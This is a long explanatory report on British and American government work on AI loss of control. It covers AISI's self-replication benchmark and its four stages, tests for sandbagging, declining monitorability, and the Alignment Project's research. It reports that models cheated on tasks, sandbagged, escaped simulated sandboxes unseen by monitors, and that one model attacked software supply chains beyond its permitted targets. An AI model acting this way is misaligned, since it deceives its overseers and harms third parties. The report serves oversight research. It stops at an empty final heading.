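The institute had not issued a new research agenda by late October 2026, but it had changed the description of its work. On the AI Security Institute's About page, it has replaced "autonomous systems" with "autonomy" and removed the reference to misuse. It now asks how capable AI systems are at doing their own AI research, copying themselves, manipulating people and "otherwise evading attempts to control them". Control and alignment have separate entries. The page puts the budget at £66 million a year. The institute's home page gives its goal as making advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial", which lists safety first even though the institute dropped that word from its name.

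Ministers also repeated the phrase "loss of control" from Narayan's parliamentary answer in a public announcement. On 12 October, the Cabinet Office's press release *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) referred to "AI loss of control risk, where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight" in a passage on protecting hospitals and utilities. The passage turned Kyle's argument about infrastructure into a policy proposal. The institute and the National Cyber Security Centre were to work out how the government should respond to incidents involving AI agents, which might unfold faster and more widely than other emergencies. This gave the institute a role in emergency planning as well as research. In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) called for machines that leave "human beings, in charge" and said the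 institute would have a significant role in developing technical standards.

On 29 November, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), went well beyond any earlier remit document. Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, and the MP who had questioned him published the transcript. Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) reports that the directors believed, though they were highly uncertain, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", partly because companies were now using AI to build their next models. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the directors as saying there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be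 adequate for much more capable systems.

Burnham told the committee that humans had to remain in control of the technology, and credited Sunak with setting up the institute. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) makes human control the "core principle" of the agreement on AI that Britain would seek as president of the G20 in 2027. The institute was to publish details of new international standards before the G20 met in Miami, and Burnham offered its expertise to other countries that wanted help with frontier model safety.

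## How the UK institute tests for loss of control

Researchers at the AI Security Institute test for the abilities an AI system would need to escape human control, because testing for loss of control directly would mean letting a system escape. They identify ways people could lose control, break each one down into the skills a system would need, and set tasks that require those skills. The institute described this procedure in its May 2025 research agenda. In 2026 its researchers also began to measure whether people can still tell what AI systems are doing.

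### From a possible failure to a test

The agenda takes two methods from nuclear power and aviation. In one, fault tree analysis, the analyst starts with an accident and works backwards to the events that could cause it, joining them with an "and" if all of them have to happen or an "or" if one is enough. The analyst then breaks down each of those events in the same way. If the accident is that an AI agent keeps running after its operators have tried to stop it, the first split might be an "or" between the stop command failing and a second copy of the agent running elsewhere. The second branch leads to an "and", because a copy needs both the model's weights and a computer to run on. This helps people design safeguards, because preventing any one event under an "and" blocks the whole branch.

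System-theoretic process analysis also covers accidents in which nothing breaks. The analyst draws a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what information comes back, then asks what would happen if each command never came, came at the wrong moment or stopped too early. For example, a company might have a program that flags odd behaviour by an AI agent, and an employee who checks the flags and can halt the agent with a switch. If the employee checks once a day and the agent finishes its jobs in ten minutes, every halt will come too late, even though the program, the employee and the switch all worked as intended. A fault tree can easily miss a problem like this. The agenda proposes similar diagrams for the AI companies' own control systems.

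To draw such maps, the researchers talk regularly with developers about current and planned safeguards. They then sketch a safety case and look for assumptions that a more capable model could break. A company might argue, for instance, that its agent is safe because a monitor reads the agent's written reasoning. That argument would fail if the model could solve hard problems without writing down its reasoning, so the researchers add this ability to their list of things to test for.

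Next the researchers break each ability into smaller ones on a directed acyclic graph, a diagram in which each arrow links a skill to a larger ability that depends on it and no path of arrows leads back to its own start. One skill can contribute to several abilities. Knowing how to run a rented server, for example, would help a model both start a copy of itself and keep the copy running, so one set of tasks provides evidence about both. The breakdown should also give earlier warning. Scores on a test of the whole ability might stay at zero for years and then rise suddenly, while scores on the component skills would have been rising throughout.

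Finally, the researchers build tasks to test the skills, often with simulated websites, programming interfaces and networks, so that a model can act without affecting real systems. They run the tasks on frontier models before and after release.

### Self-replication as a worked example

RepliBench, the AI Security Institute's benchmark for self-replication, is one product of this process. The agenda described it as 50 tasks, and the later *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts 20 evaluations, each of which can contain several tasks. The institute sorts them into four stages that a system would have to complete to copy itself across the internet. The table gives a simplified example for each stage and the best score among the five strongest models of late 2025.

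| Stage | Example of what a model has to do | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain weights | Copy a model's weights out of a mock network | 80% |
| Obtain computing power | Buy server time from a cloud provider | 84% |
| Replicate | Get a working copy running on the new machine | 46% |
| Persist | Keep access to that machine over time | 70% |

One of the smaller tasks in the second stage is passing an identity check. A model needs money and an account to buy server time, and financial services check identity before they open an account.

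A system would need to get through all four stages. If each score were the chance of passing that stage, and the stages were independent, the chance of passing all four would be 0.80 × 0.84 × 0.46 × 0.70, or about 22%. This is only a rough illustration. It overstates the models' chances by using the best score by any model at each stage and ignoring the possibility that somebody notices, but a real system might be able to try again after a failure. The result depends heavily on the weakest stage, replication. Raising that score from 46% to 90% would nearly double the total, whereas raising the score for computing power to 90% would barely change it.

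The institute concluded that models were good at the early stages and struggled with the later ones. This is clearly right about replication, but a score of 70% for persistence seems too high to count as struggling.

RepliBench's best-known result is a rise in success rates, from less than 5% for the best model of early 2023 to over 60% for two models by summer 2025. These figures cover only 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations, and the institute still thought models unlikely to replicate themselves under real conditions. Success also rose in the institute's tests of ordinary software work, from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025 on tasks that take a person at least an hour.

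These results are for models that are more than a year old, and current models would probably score higher. The best recent evidence comes from hacking, which a model could also use to escape. In December 2025 the institute estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. It has since estimated that the doubling time is a few months and is getting shorter.

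In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest practice network so far. Earlier networks usually contained a weakness planted for the model to find. Zero Energy has no planted weakness, and security specialists had reviewed its design. The test was meant to show whether a model could still find a way in, and both OpenAI models tested did, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a member of the public would not get the same performance. The team that ran the test is now called Cyber and Autonomous Systems, which suggests that the institute no longer treats the two subjects as separate.

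### Sandbagging

These scores are of little use unless the model was trying to do well. A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms in a test, could reach the public with a dangerous ability that nobody had found. The agenda describes three forms of sandbagging that the researchers wanted to test for. A model might do something undesirable so rarely that a limited number of runs would miss it, wait for evidence that testing was over, or recognise the test and do badly on purpose.

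The first form arises partly from the small number of runs. For the *Trends Report*, the institute usually ran each task ten times per model. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 runs, there is a 99% chance that it won't misbehave in any of the ten.

By late 2025 the institute had shown that some models could sandbag when told to, including openly available models several generations behind the frontier. It had also tried two kinds of detector. Monitors read a model's answers and its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem. Probes are small programs that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. On small models, the probes worked well at every level of difficulty, while the monitors got worse as the tasks got harder. Both were less accurate on a larger model doing a longer task with software tools.

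The researchers suggest this is because a detector can't easily tell deliberate failure from a genuine mistake, and models make more genuine mistakes on hard tasks. They also found sandbagging harder to detect in models they had trained to imitate weaker ones than in models they had simply told to underperform. This is worrying because in a real case nobody would have told the model to underperform. The AI Security Institute later compared ten detection methods in an auditing game, in which one team prepares models that may be sandbagging and another tries to identify which ones are.

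To check whether models sandbag without being told to, the institute ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests. It found no model reasoning about an intention to underperform. If the monitor would have caught every case, and each transcript was equally likely to contain one, finding none in 2,700 suggests a true rate below about 1 in 900. But the monitor only read what the models wrote, and the institute acknowledged that models could be sandbagging in ways it could not detect. In a few transcripts, models noticed they were being evaluated and acted differently.

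### Ability and inclination

The *Trends Report* defines self-replication as a model copying itself without an explicit prompt to do so, but RepliBench tests whether a model can do it when instructed. Even a perfect score would not show whether a model would try it unprompted. The tasks are also simpler than conditions outside the laboratory, where a model would have to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing.

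Capability scores can also be too low or too high. They can be too low because testers who have a few weeks with an unreleased model may not find the best way of using it. One of the AI Security Institute's teams therefore works almost entirely on getting the highest possible performance out of models, but the institute says it may still be underestimating what they can do. Scores can be too high when models cheat, because a model that finds a shortcut through a badly built task gets credit for a skill it may not have. Every model the institute had examined for cheating attempted it. The models didn't reliably admit it when asked, and their written reasoning often showed no sign of it. The cheating is also evidence about propensity, because nobody had told the models to cheat.

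The agenda had promised direct tests of propensity, but in December 2025 the institute had little to report. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the government's press release on the *Trends Report*, said that no model in the institute's tests had shown "harmful or spontaneous behaviour". This was slightly too strong even then, because some models had changed their behaviour when they noticed they were being tested.

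By September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would attack targets outside the permitted ones during a hacking evaluation. The test took place before the model's release, and other language models simulated the entire setting, so nothing the model did had any real effect. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) describes how the model created fake identities and attempted supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that the real target relies on. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model also put malicious code into simulated open-source projects. The 29.2% rate was higher than the rates for two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

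The institute measured the 29.2% with the filters that are supposed to block such activity turned off, because it wanted to see what the model would attempt without them. The figure therefore doesn't predict how often the released product would do this. It also comes from scenarios that the testers wrote to resemble earlier incidents, and a different set would have given a different number. The comparison between models is more informative, since all three faced the same kind of test. A model might also behave worse in a simulation because it recognises one, but that is limited reassurance, because agents had recently done similar things to real targets during evaluations, including in one of the institute's own.

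That incident changed how the institute tests. It had given agents open internet access to make tests more realistic, since an attacker would have it. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 1 October 2026) reported that the institute had restricted internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they ran and reconsidered their design. The institute had paused its riskiest hacking tests in the meantime and could now resume most of its work. More secure tests are usually less realistic, so scores may diverge further from performance in real conditions for the abilities that matter most.

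### The turn to oversight in 2026

The institute's newer work starts from the possibility that models will be both able and inclined to cause harm, in which case detection would matter a lot. It now has an agentic risk modelling team, which works out how AI agents could come to cause harm. The Control team stress-tests safeguards against models that try to get round them. The most substantial results have come from researchers working on model transparency.

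*Loss of Oversight*, published by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues on 21 May 2026, surveys how people currently oversee AI systems and how that might change. The researchers interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, governments, non-profits and universities, and reviewed the literature. They use "oversight" for three activities: auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use, and investigating after something has gone wrong. Their central finding is that current oversight "rests on foundations that are likely to erode" unless somebody intervenes.

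AISI's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, lists four things an overseer can examine: a model's internal activity, its chain of thought, its actions in the outside world, and its messages to other AI systems. Each is useful only because of some property that today's models happen to have. For example, reading the chain of thought works because models do much of their reasoning in text, and behavioural tests work because models are not yet very good at gaming them. Nobody designed these properties to last, and the researchers identified more than twenty ways oversight could deteriorate. Some had already begun, such as models' growing ability to recognise a test.

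The experts disagreed about how serious this was, and several of their disagreements concern what would happen if one source of evidence disappeared:

- **Will models stop reasoning in text?** Some designs let a model do all its reasoning in internal states that people can't read. If these designs took over, overseers would lose one of their best sources of information.
- **Is it enough to watch what a model does?** If so, developers could rely on blocking or undoing suspicious actions. If not, they would need strong evidence before deployment that the model is aligned.
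- **Do staged temptations reveal anything?** Testers sometimes give a model an apparent opportunity to misbehave. How much they learn depends on whether the model takes the situation to be real.
- **Does training for openness carry over?** A model that has learned to be honest about its reasoning in training may or may not be honest elsewhere.

*Loss of Oversight* is mainly a forecast, and interviews with experts are fairly weak evidence about the future of a technology that changes this fast. The institute wrote that existing oversight methods largely work well on today's systems. In a personal comment on the forum LessWrong, the lead author, Taylor, called current oversight "pretty decent" and "Not great, not terrible". But the survey found that hardly anyone was routinely measuring the properties on which oversight depends, so some of it could disappear unnoticed. The researchers recommended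 that developers track these properties and report changes, avoid design choices that destroy them, and invest in other methods as a fallback.

The institute then began tracking the properties in its own tests of unreleased models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) published the results on 2 December in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. They found that many of the properties were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), published the same day, defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The monitor is often another AI model (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

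*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技, describes the main measurements. In the first, researchers gave models mathematics problems and didn't let them write out their working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student several times as long as the hardest ones any earlier model had solved. A model that can do this has less need to write out the reasoning that monitors read. In the second, researchers told models to keep certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still had trouble keeping it up over very long texts.

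The third measurement came from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a model can reach. Researchers told models to try to get out while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. Recent models escaped unnoticed in a clearly larger share of attempts than earlier ones. This result is less dramatic given that the rise appeared in the weakest sandbox, the testers had turned off the models' safeguards, and the highest escape rate, from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to take part. The monitor also caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

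All three experiments measured what models can do when instructed to. The institute had no figures for how often models hide their reasoning in ordinary use, so the trend is in ability, as it was with RepliBench. In 96% of runs of one pre-release evaluation, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, which weakens the evidence from every propensity test the institute runs.

The developers have reported much the same trend, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of the institute's methods. According to 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than previous versions. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined what affects two of the same properties, reasoning without written text and control over what the text contains, and called both imperfect stand-ins for monitorability.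 Better basic training and some design changes improved models' ability to reason without written text, while reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models could increase their control over the text. The paper's forecast is that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. If that is right, the problem is a by-product of ordinary progress, and a developer can't avoid it just by deciding not to build secretive models. It also matters for OpenAI's own safety cases, because the company describes monitorability as a core pillar of them.

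The institute still considers monitoring worthwhile, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. It sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

### Preparing for an incident

The government had commissioned work on what should happen if tests and monitors both fail, and in July 2025 RAND Europe reported to it on preparing for loss-of-control incidents. RAND Europe recommended a shared definition, with criteria for detecting an incident. That looks harder to carry out after the December findings, because criteria are useful only if somebody can observe whether a system meets them. When an agent does something destructive, officials will want to know whether it made a mistake, followed a criminal's instructions or was working against its operators, since each would call for a different response. The agent's written reasoning is one of the first things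 an investigator would examine. The institute will face this problem as it helps to plan the national response to such incidents.

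## The Alignment Project and UK funding for research on misaligned AI

The UK institute also funds outside research on how to build AI systems that would not try to escape human control. The money comes through the Alignment Project, an international fund the institute launched on 30 July 2025. Narayan gave the risk of AI evading human control as the reason for setting up the fund when answering the parliamentary question on that risk.

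### Why the institute pays outsiders

The AI Security Institute's Alignment team set out the reasoning behind the fund in a research agenda published in May 2025. The team wrote that "no known technical mitigations are reliable past AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that roughly matches people across most intellectual work). If that is right, the methods that keep today's models behaving as intended may fail on the systems that companies are trying to build next.

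The team also thought that alignment researchers were poorly coordinated. A usable method needs a theory of why it should work, experiments that check the theory on real models, and engineering that makes it cheap enough to adopt. The most useful work for one researcher therefore depends on what the others are doing, which is hard to see from outside. So researchers pick problems that are elegant or easy to test, and neglect more important ones.

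The team chose to split the problem into well-defined subproblems and pay specialists in established fields to solve them. A complexity theorist who has never thought about AI risk can work on a precisely stated question in complexity theory. Most of the questions don't depend on each other, so many people can work at once without joining the institute or understanding the whole plan. The team thought the existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many alignment theorists.

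It began with honesty, because a deceptive system can hide what its overseers most need to know. Honesty is also easier to define than human values in general, and people could ask an honest system whether a plan would cause harm.

The team wanted evidence in the form of an "asymptotic guarantee", a proof that a training process will produce a system with some property if it gets enough data, time and computing capacity. Tests on current models may reveal too little about much more capable ones, and a full formal proof about a particular neural network is probably not feasible. An asymptotic guarantee would still allow a small rate of failure. Standard learning theory treats such failures as random, but a system that is honest 99.9% of the time might lie only on the questions that matter most.

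### From a safety case sketch to a research question

A safety case sketch is a draft argument that a system is safe, with the gaps left visible so that other people can try to fill them. The team's first one concerned debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judges. The hope is that the judge can settle questions that would be too hard to answer alone, because each debater has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. A developer relying on debate would have to defend four claims:

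1. Training has taught the systems to play the game well.
2. The game rewards correct answers if the systems play it well enough.
3. The system will behave in much the same way after deployment.
4. Correct answers most of the time are enough for safety.

The second claim has a known gap, the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can quickly produce a long argument with an error hidden in it, and an honest opponent may need exponentially longer to find the error. The judge then hears a plausible case with no refutation, and training rewards the dishonest debater. The research question is whether some set of rules would let an honest debater win with about as much effort as a dishonest one.

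The sketch relied on a partial answer called prover-estimator debate, which works when an argument is stable, meaning that small errors in its steps don't overturn the conclusion. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives simpler rules with stronger guarantees for the same class of arguments. In its example, an AI called Alice defends a claim that holds if most of the published papers on a subject are sound and support it. She says that two thirds of them are sound and support it. If the claim is false, no more than half are and do, so she must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. Her opponent, Bob, picks one of her supporting papers at random, and the chance that she is wrong about it is at least 1/6 ÷ 2/3, or one in four.

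If Alice instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support her, a single error would overturn the majority, so Bob would have to check all 50. Under the new rules, Alice loses if Bob shows that her argument is too fragile.

The saving is much larger when each piece of evidence also has to be broken down. If each claim splits into 99 sub-claims, three layers produce 970,299 claims at the bottom. If Bob has a one in four chance of following a lie at each layer, he reaches a false claim at the bottom once in 64 attempts on average, and 300 attempts would catch Alice more than 99% of the time.

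The main weakness is the stability requirement, because the Alignment team expected most real arguments to contain at least one step on which the whole argument depends. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it uses people's judgements without assuming anything about how they reach them. Further progress may therefore depend on what researchers can safely assume about human judges, which is partly a question for cognitive science.

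The first claim looks shakier. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) pointed out that earlier theorists had mostly analysed the game and ignored whether models would learn to play it. They found cases in which opposed debaters cannot learn the right answers but cooperating ones can, after a limited number of mistakes. They also showed that a few wrong verdicts from the judge can cause the learner to make many times as many mistakes. The fourth claim has a gap too. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that an honest debater can still disclose information that it should have kept private.

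### Money, partners and grants

The UK government's grant notice, *The Alignment Project*, describes a £15 million fund. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic contributed computing resources, and private investors offered venture capital for commercial alignment products. More partners joined in February 2026.

| Kind of partner | At launch | Joined in February 2026 |
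|---|---|---|
| Public bodies | Canadian AI Safety Institute; UK Research and Innovation; Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | Australian AI Safety Institute |
| Technology companies | Amazon Web Services; Anthropic | OpenAI (£5.6 million); Microsoft |
| Research organisations, philanthropies and investors | Canadian Institute for Advanced Research; Schmidt Sciences; Halcyon Futures; Safe AI Fund | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund; Sympatico Ventures; Renaissance Philanthropy |

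Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The maximum was five times the £200,000 per project that UK AISI's *Grants* lists for the institute's earlier Challenge Fund for AI safety and security research. Universities, start-ups, non-profits and independent teams anywhere in the world could apply, according to ResearchConnect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks*. Successful applicants could also get cloud computing credits and regular advice from the institute's researchers.

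The fund had two research goals, which match the work of the institute's Control and Alignment teams. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* describes the goals as preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions "even when they may attempt" to, and designing systems that don't attempt such actions. The detailed questions are grouped by discipline, from the most theoretical to the most empirical. The disciplines include cryptography, complexity theory, learning theory, cognitive science and benchmark design.

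On 20 February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in India, ministers announced the first 60 awards, to projects in eight countries. The total available had risen to over £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That is an average of about £450,000 a project. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 of them.

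One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, for a system called Scientist AI. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The developers train the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk of hidden aims. Bengio sits on the Project's advisory board, though expert reviewers and a separate moderation board assessed the full proposals.

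Another grant went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who study optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. It is hard to predict which of many possible solutions today's optimisers will reach. Silverstein and Ganguli's method is meant to reach solutions with known probabilities, and the project will test whether this gives developers a practical way to steer training towards aligned solutions.

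### An early result and the missing second round

At least one project that received Alignment Project funding published results in September 2026. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies the economics of incentives to AI agents whose aims and abilities are unknown. It starts from the premise that a system can hide an ability but can't fake one it lacks. For instance, a strong chess program can lose on purpose, but a weak one can't win just by choosing to. The paper uses this premise to derive a version of the revelation principle, a result that lets a designer consider only rules under which the agent does best by reporting truthfully and following instructions. One application is to sandbagging, in which a system deliberately underperforms to hide what it can do. The examples are deliberately simplified, and it is a strong assumption that a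 real model would respond to incentives as consistently as the agents in the theory.

Other research from the same month supports the Alignment team's doubts about existing methods. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined a way to give a model values by training it on many documents about them before the final stages of training. Their models acted as dispatchers choosing crews for trading ships. Some were first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules even when this costs more. The researchers then trained these models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice.

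In tests where the two motives conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers changed 164 of the examples to favour profit, the figure fell to 13%. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as much as before, so asking about its values would not have revealed the change. The setting was fictional, and Baines and colleagues acknowledged that companies may use better versions of the technique than the public ones they tested.

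The government had promised a second round of grants for summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed. It describes a similar programme in 2026 as "unlikely", without giving a reason, and says the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

Several of the people behind the Project had left the institute by then. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, and members of the Alignment team founded a non-profit, now called Resolution, with researchers from Timaeus, an alignment theory group. Their announcement has the heading "Alignment is not on track". The departures may explain why there was no second round, although neither the institute nor Resolution has said so.

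### Company money, small sums and short timelines

OpenAI, whose models the institute tests, is contributing about a fifth of the fund for the institute's research programme. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reported the new money "amid questions over digital sovereignty", which concern a country's dependence on foreign technology firms. Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board, is one of the Project's advisers.

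According to Particle's *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*, OpenAI said its money would not influence which projects were chosen, and the institute runs the selection. Mia Glaese, an OpenAI vice-president, said the company contributed because the field needs independent teams testing different assumptions. These statements leave open whether company money affects which questions researchers choose to ask.

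Irving and his colleagues say they are keeping Resolution outside the companies because they believe safety research there has narrowed to too few ideas, most of them purely empirical, and because they "might need to yell" if they find only obstacles. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed the new organisation in *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) and agreed that being able to raise the alarm is valuable.

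The fund's size also drew criticism. Quinn, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, asked whether investment in safety could keep pace with the industry's growth. At the launch, Transformer called the fund a meaningful addition because Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, had spent about $12 million on comparable projects the year before. But ARIA, one of the Project's partners, already had a £59 million programme on safeguarded AI.

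Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a single award worth more than four times the Alignment Project's total, although $52 million of it depends on hiring and computing needs. The grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation, while the Alignment Project took nearly seven months from its launch to its first awards.

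The best defence of the smaller sum is that theoretical research costs little. Most theorists need salaries and some computing time but no large training runs, and a grant of £450,000 can support a small team for a year or two. The Project also attracted far more applicants than it could fund, so a lack of money seems to have constrained the field.

Time may be a harder constraint than money. In an interview published by Tom Reed, Irving said he expected superintelligence in roughly two to three years, which leaves time for one or two ordinary academic grants. Debate is one of several methods of scalable oversight, the supervision of AI on tasks that people can't easily check. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) states that, as of October 2026, there was still no documented case of a leading company using such protocols in production. However, Li and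 colleagues cite large-scale training for mathematics in which one model criticised a proof and another criticised the criticism, so related ideas can reach real systems.

To address the shortage of time, Resolution plans to have AI do much of the research. Its founders point out that AI systems can now settle open problems in mathematics. They also argue that theory makes automation safer, because researchers can check both proofs and experiments to filter out false progress.

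This works best for precisely stated problems, and much of alignment research isn't like that. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) gives the example of judging how relevant an experiment is to whether the next AI agent is scheming, or secretly working against its developers. Current oversight protocols rely on a person answering each such sub-question clearly and correctly, but experts may disagree, and one misjudgement could invalidate the whole safety argument. Resolution's founders cite this work and say they are not confident that automation will succeed in time, even if the AI systems doing the research are not scheming.

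## Evasion of human control in US policy under Biden

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. The order defines a class of powerful AI models and gives three examples of what could make one dangerous. The third is "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Unlike the British papers of that autumn, the order had legal force, and it required companies to report to the government. But the phrase about evading control had little effect on which companies reported, and even less on what the new American institute tested.

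### What the definition covered

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) calls these models "dual-use foundation models". To qualify, a model must be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), have at least tens of billions of parameters, and be usable in a wide range of contexts. It must also perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it does, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety.

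The three examples illustrate that last condition. In the first two, a model makes it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or enables powerful cyber-attacks by automating the search for software weaknesses. The words "such as" introduce the list, so a model could meet the definition without matching any of the examples.

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests did not exempt it from the definition. In an annotated reading of the order for CNAS (2023), a national security think tank in Washington, Paul Scharre explained that this was because anyone who can retrain a model can often remove its refusals for a few hundred dollars.

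The third example is ambiguous about who does the evading. It could be a model that hides its actions from its developer, or a person who uses a model to hide from inspectors. The first reading is more natural, since "human control" is a strange thing for a human to evade, but "permitting" makes the model sound like a tool. The example also covers any model capable of this, whether or not it is inclined to do it.

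### Reporting duties and the computing threshold

The order gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing such models or intended to. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a statute that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. Companies had to report three things:

- their training activities, and how they protected them against sophisticated threats;
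- who owned and held the model weights, and how they were secured;
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws.

Until NIST, the government's standards agency, issued guidance on red-teaming, the results had to cover biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, whether a model could affect physical or online events by operating software, and whether it could copy or spread itself. Self-replication was a more practical subject to test than the evasion of oversight, the third example in the definition, because a tester can set a model the task of copying itself. It is much less obvious how to test whether a model would evade oversight.

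Until the secretary set other technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second also had to report them. A cluster of that size would take just under twelve days to reach 10^26 operations at full speed, or about five weeks at a third of that speed.

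The duty would therefore have exempted a model trained with 10^25 operations even if it was very good at deceiving people, while covering a harmless model above the threshold. It made sense to base the duty on computing power because a company knows roughly how much a training run will use before it starts, but can't know whether the finished model will be able to deceive people. A duty based on deception would also have relied on companies to label their own products as deceptive. However, computing power is only a rough guide to danger. Omaar (2024), writing on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to the use of computing thresholds.

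Commerce first collected the information through a mandatory survey sent out on 26 January 2024. In September, its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). Companies planning a training run above 10^26 operations within six months would notify the bureau each quarter and answer its questions within 30 days. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, and noted that the order's threshold was higher than the number of operations used to train all or virtually all models then in use.

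The draft regulation repeated the whole definition, including the evasion of human control, but a company's duty to report depended only on computing power. The bureau's reasons for the rule also had little to do with loss of control. Because the Defense Production Act is about the industrial base, the bureau argued that military suppliers would need AI models that were available, reliable and secure against attack. It mentioned accidents caused by unpredictable products, but it asked for the results of tests for self-replication in a passage about foreign adversaries and non-state groups using AI against the United States. It therefore treated a model's ability to spread by itself as something an enemy might use.

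Companies' answers were confidential, so the public cannot know what they reported about self-replication. Commerce had not finalised the reporting rule by mid-November 2024, according to the entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

### An institute the order did not create

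The order gave NIST jobs that included writing guidelines for red-teaming and creating benchmarks for harmful capabilities, for example in cybersecurity and biosecurity. It did not mention an AI safety institute. Commerce announced one later that week, while its secretary, Gina Raimondo, was in Britain for the summit. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) presents the new body as a way to carry out the department's duties under the order. The institute was to develop standards for testing AI models and authenticating AI-generated content, and to provide places where researchers could test for emerging risks.

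The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency it already ran. A later secretary could therefore rename or close the institute without asking Congress, but the institute did not depend on Executive Order 14110 remaining in force.

Raimondo released a strategic vision for the institute in May 2024, as the AI Seoul Summit opened. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* describes it as the department's approach to AI safety and presents it alongside a plan for a global network of institutes. The institute's draft guidance for developers, released two months later, reveals more about how its staff interpreted the order's third example.

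### How evasion became misuse

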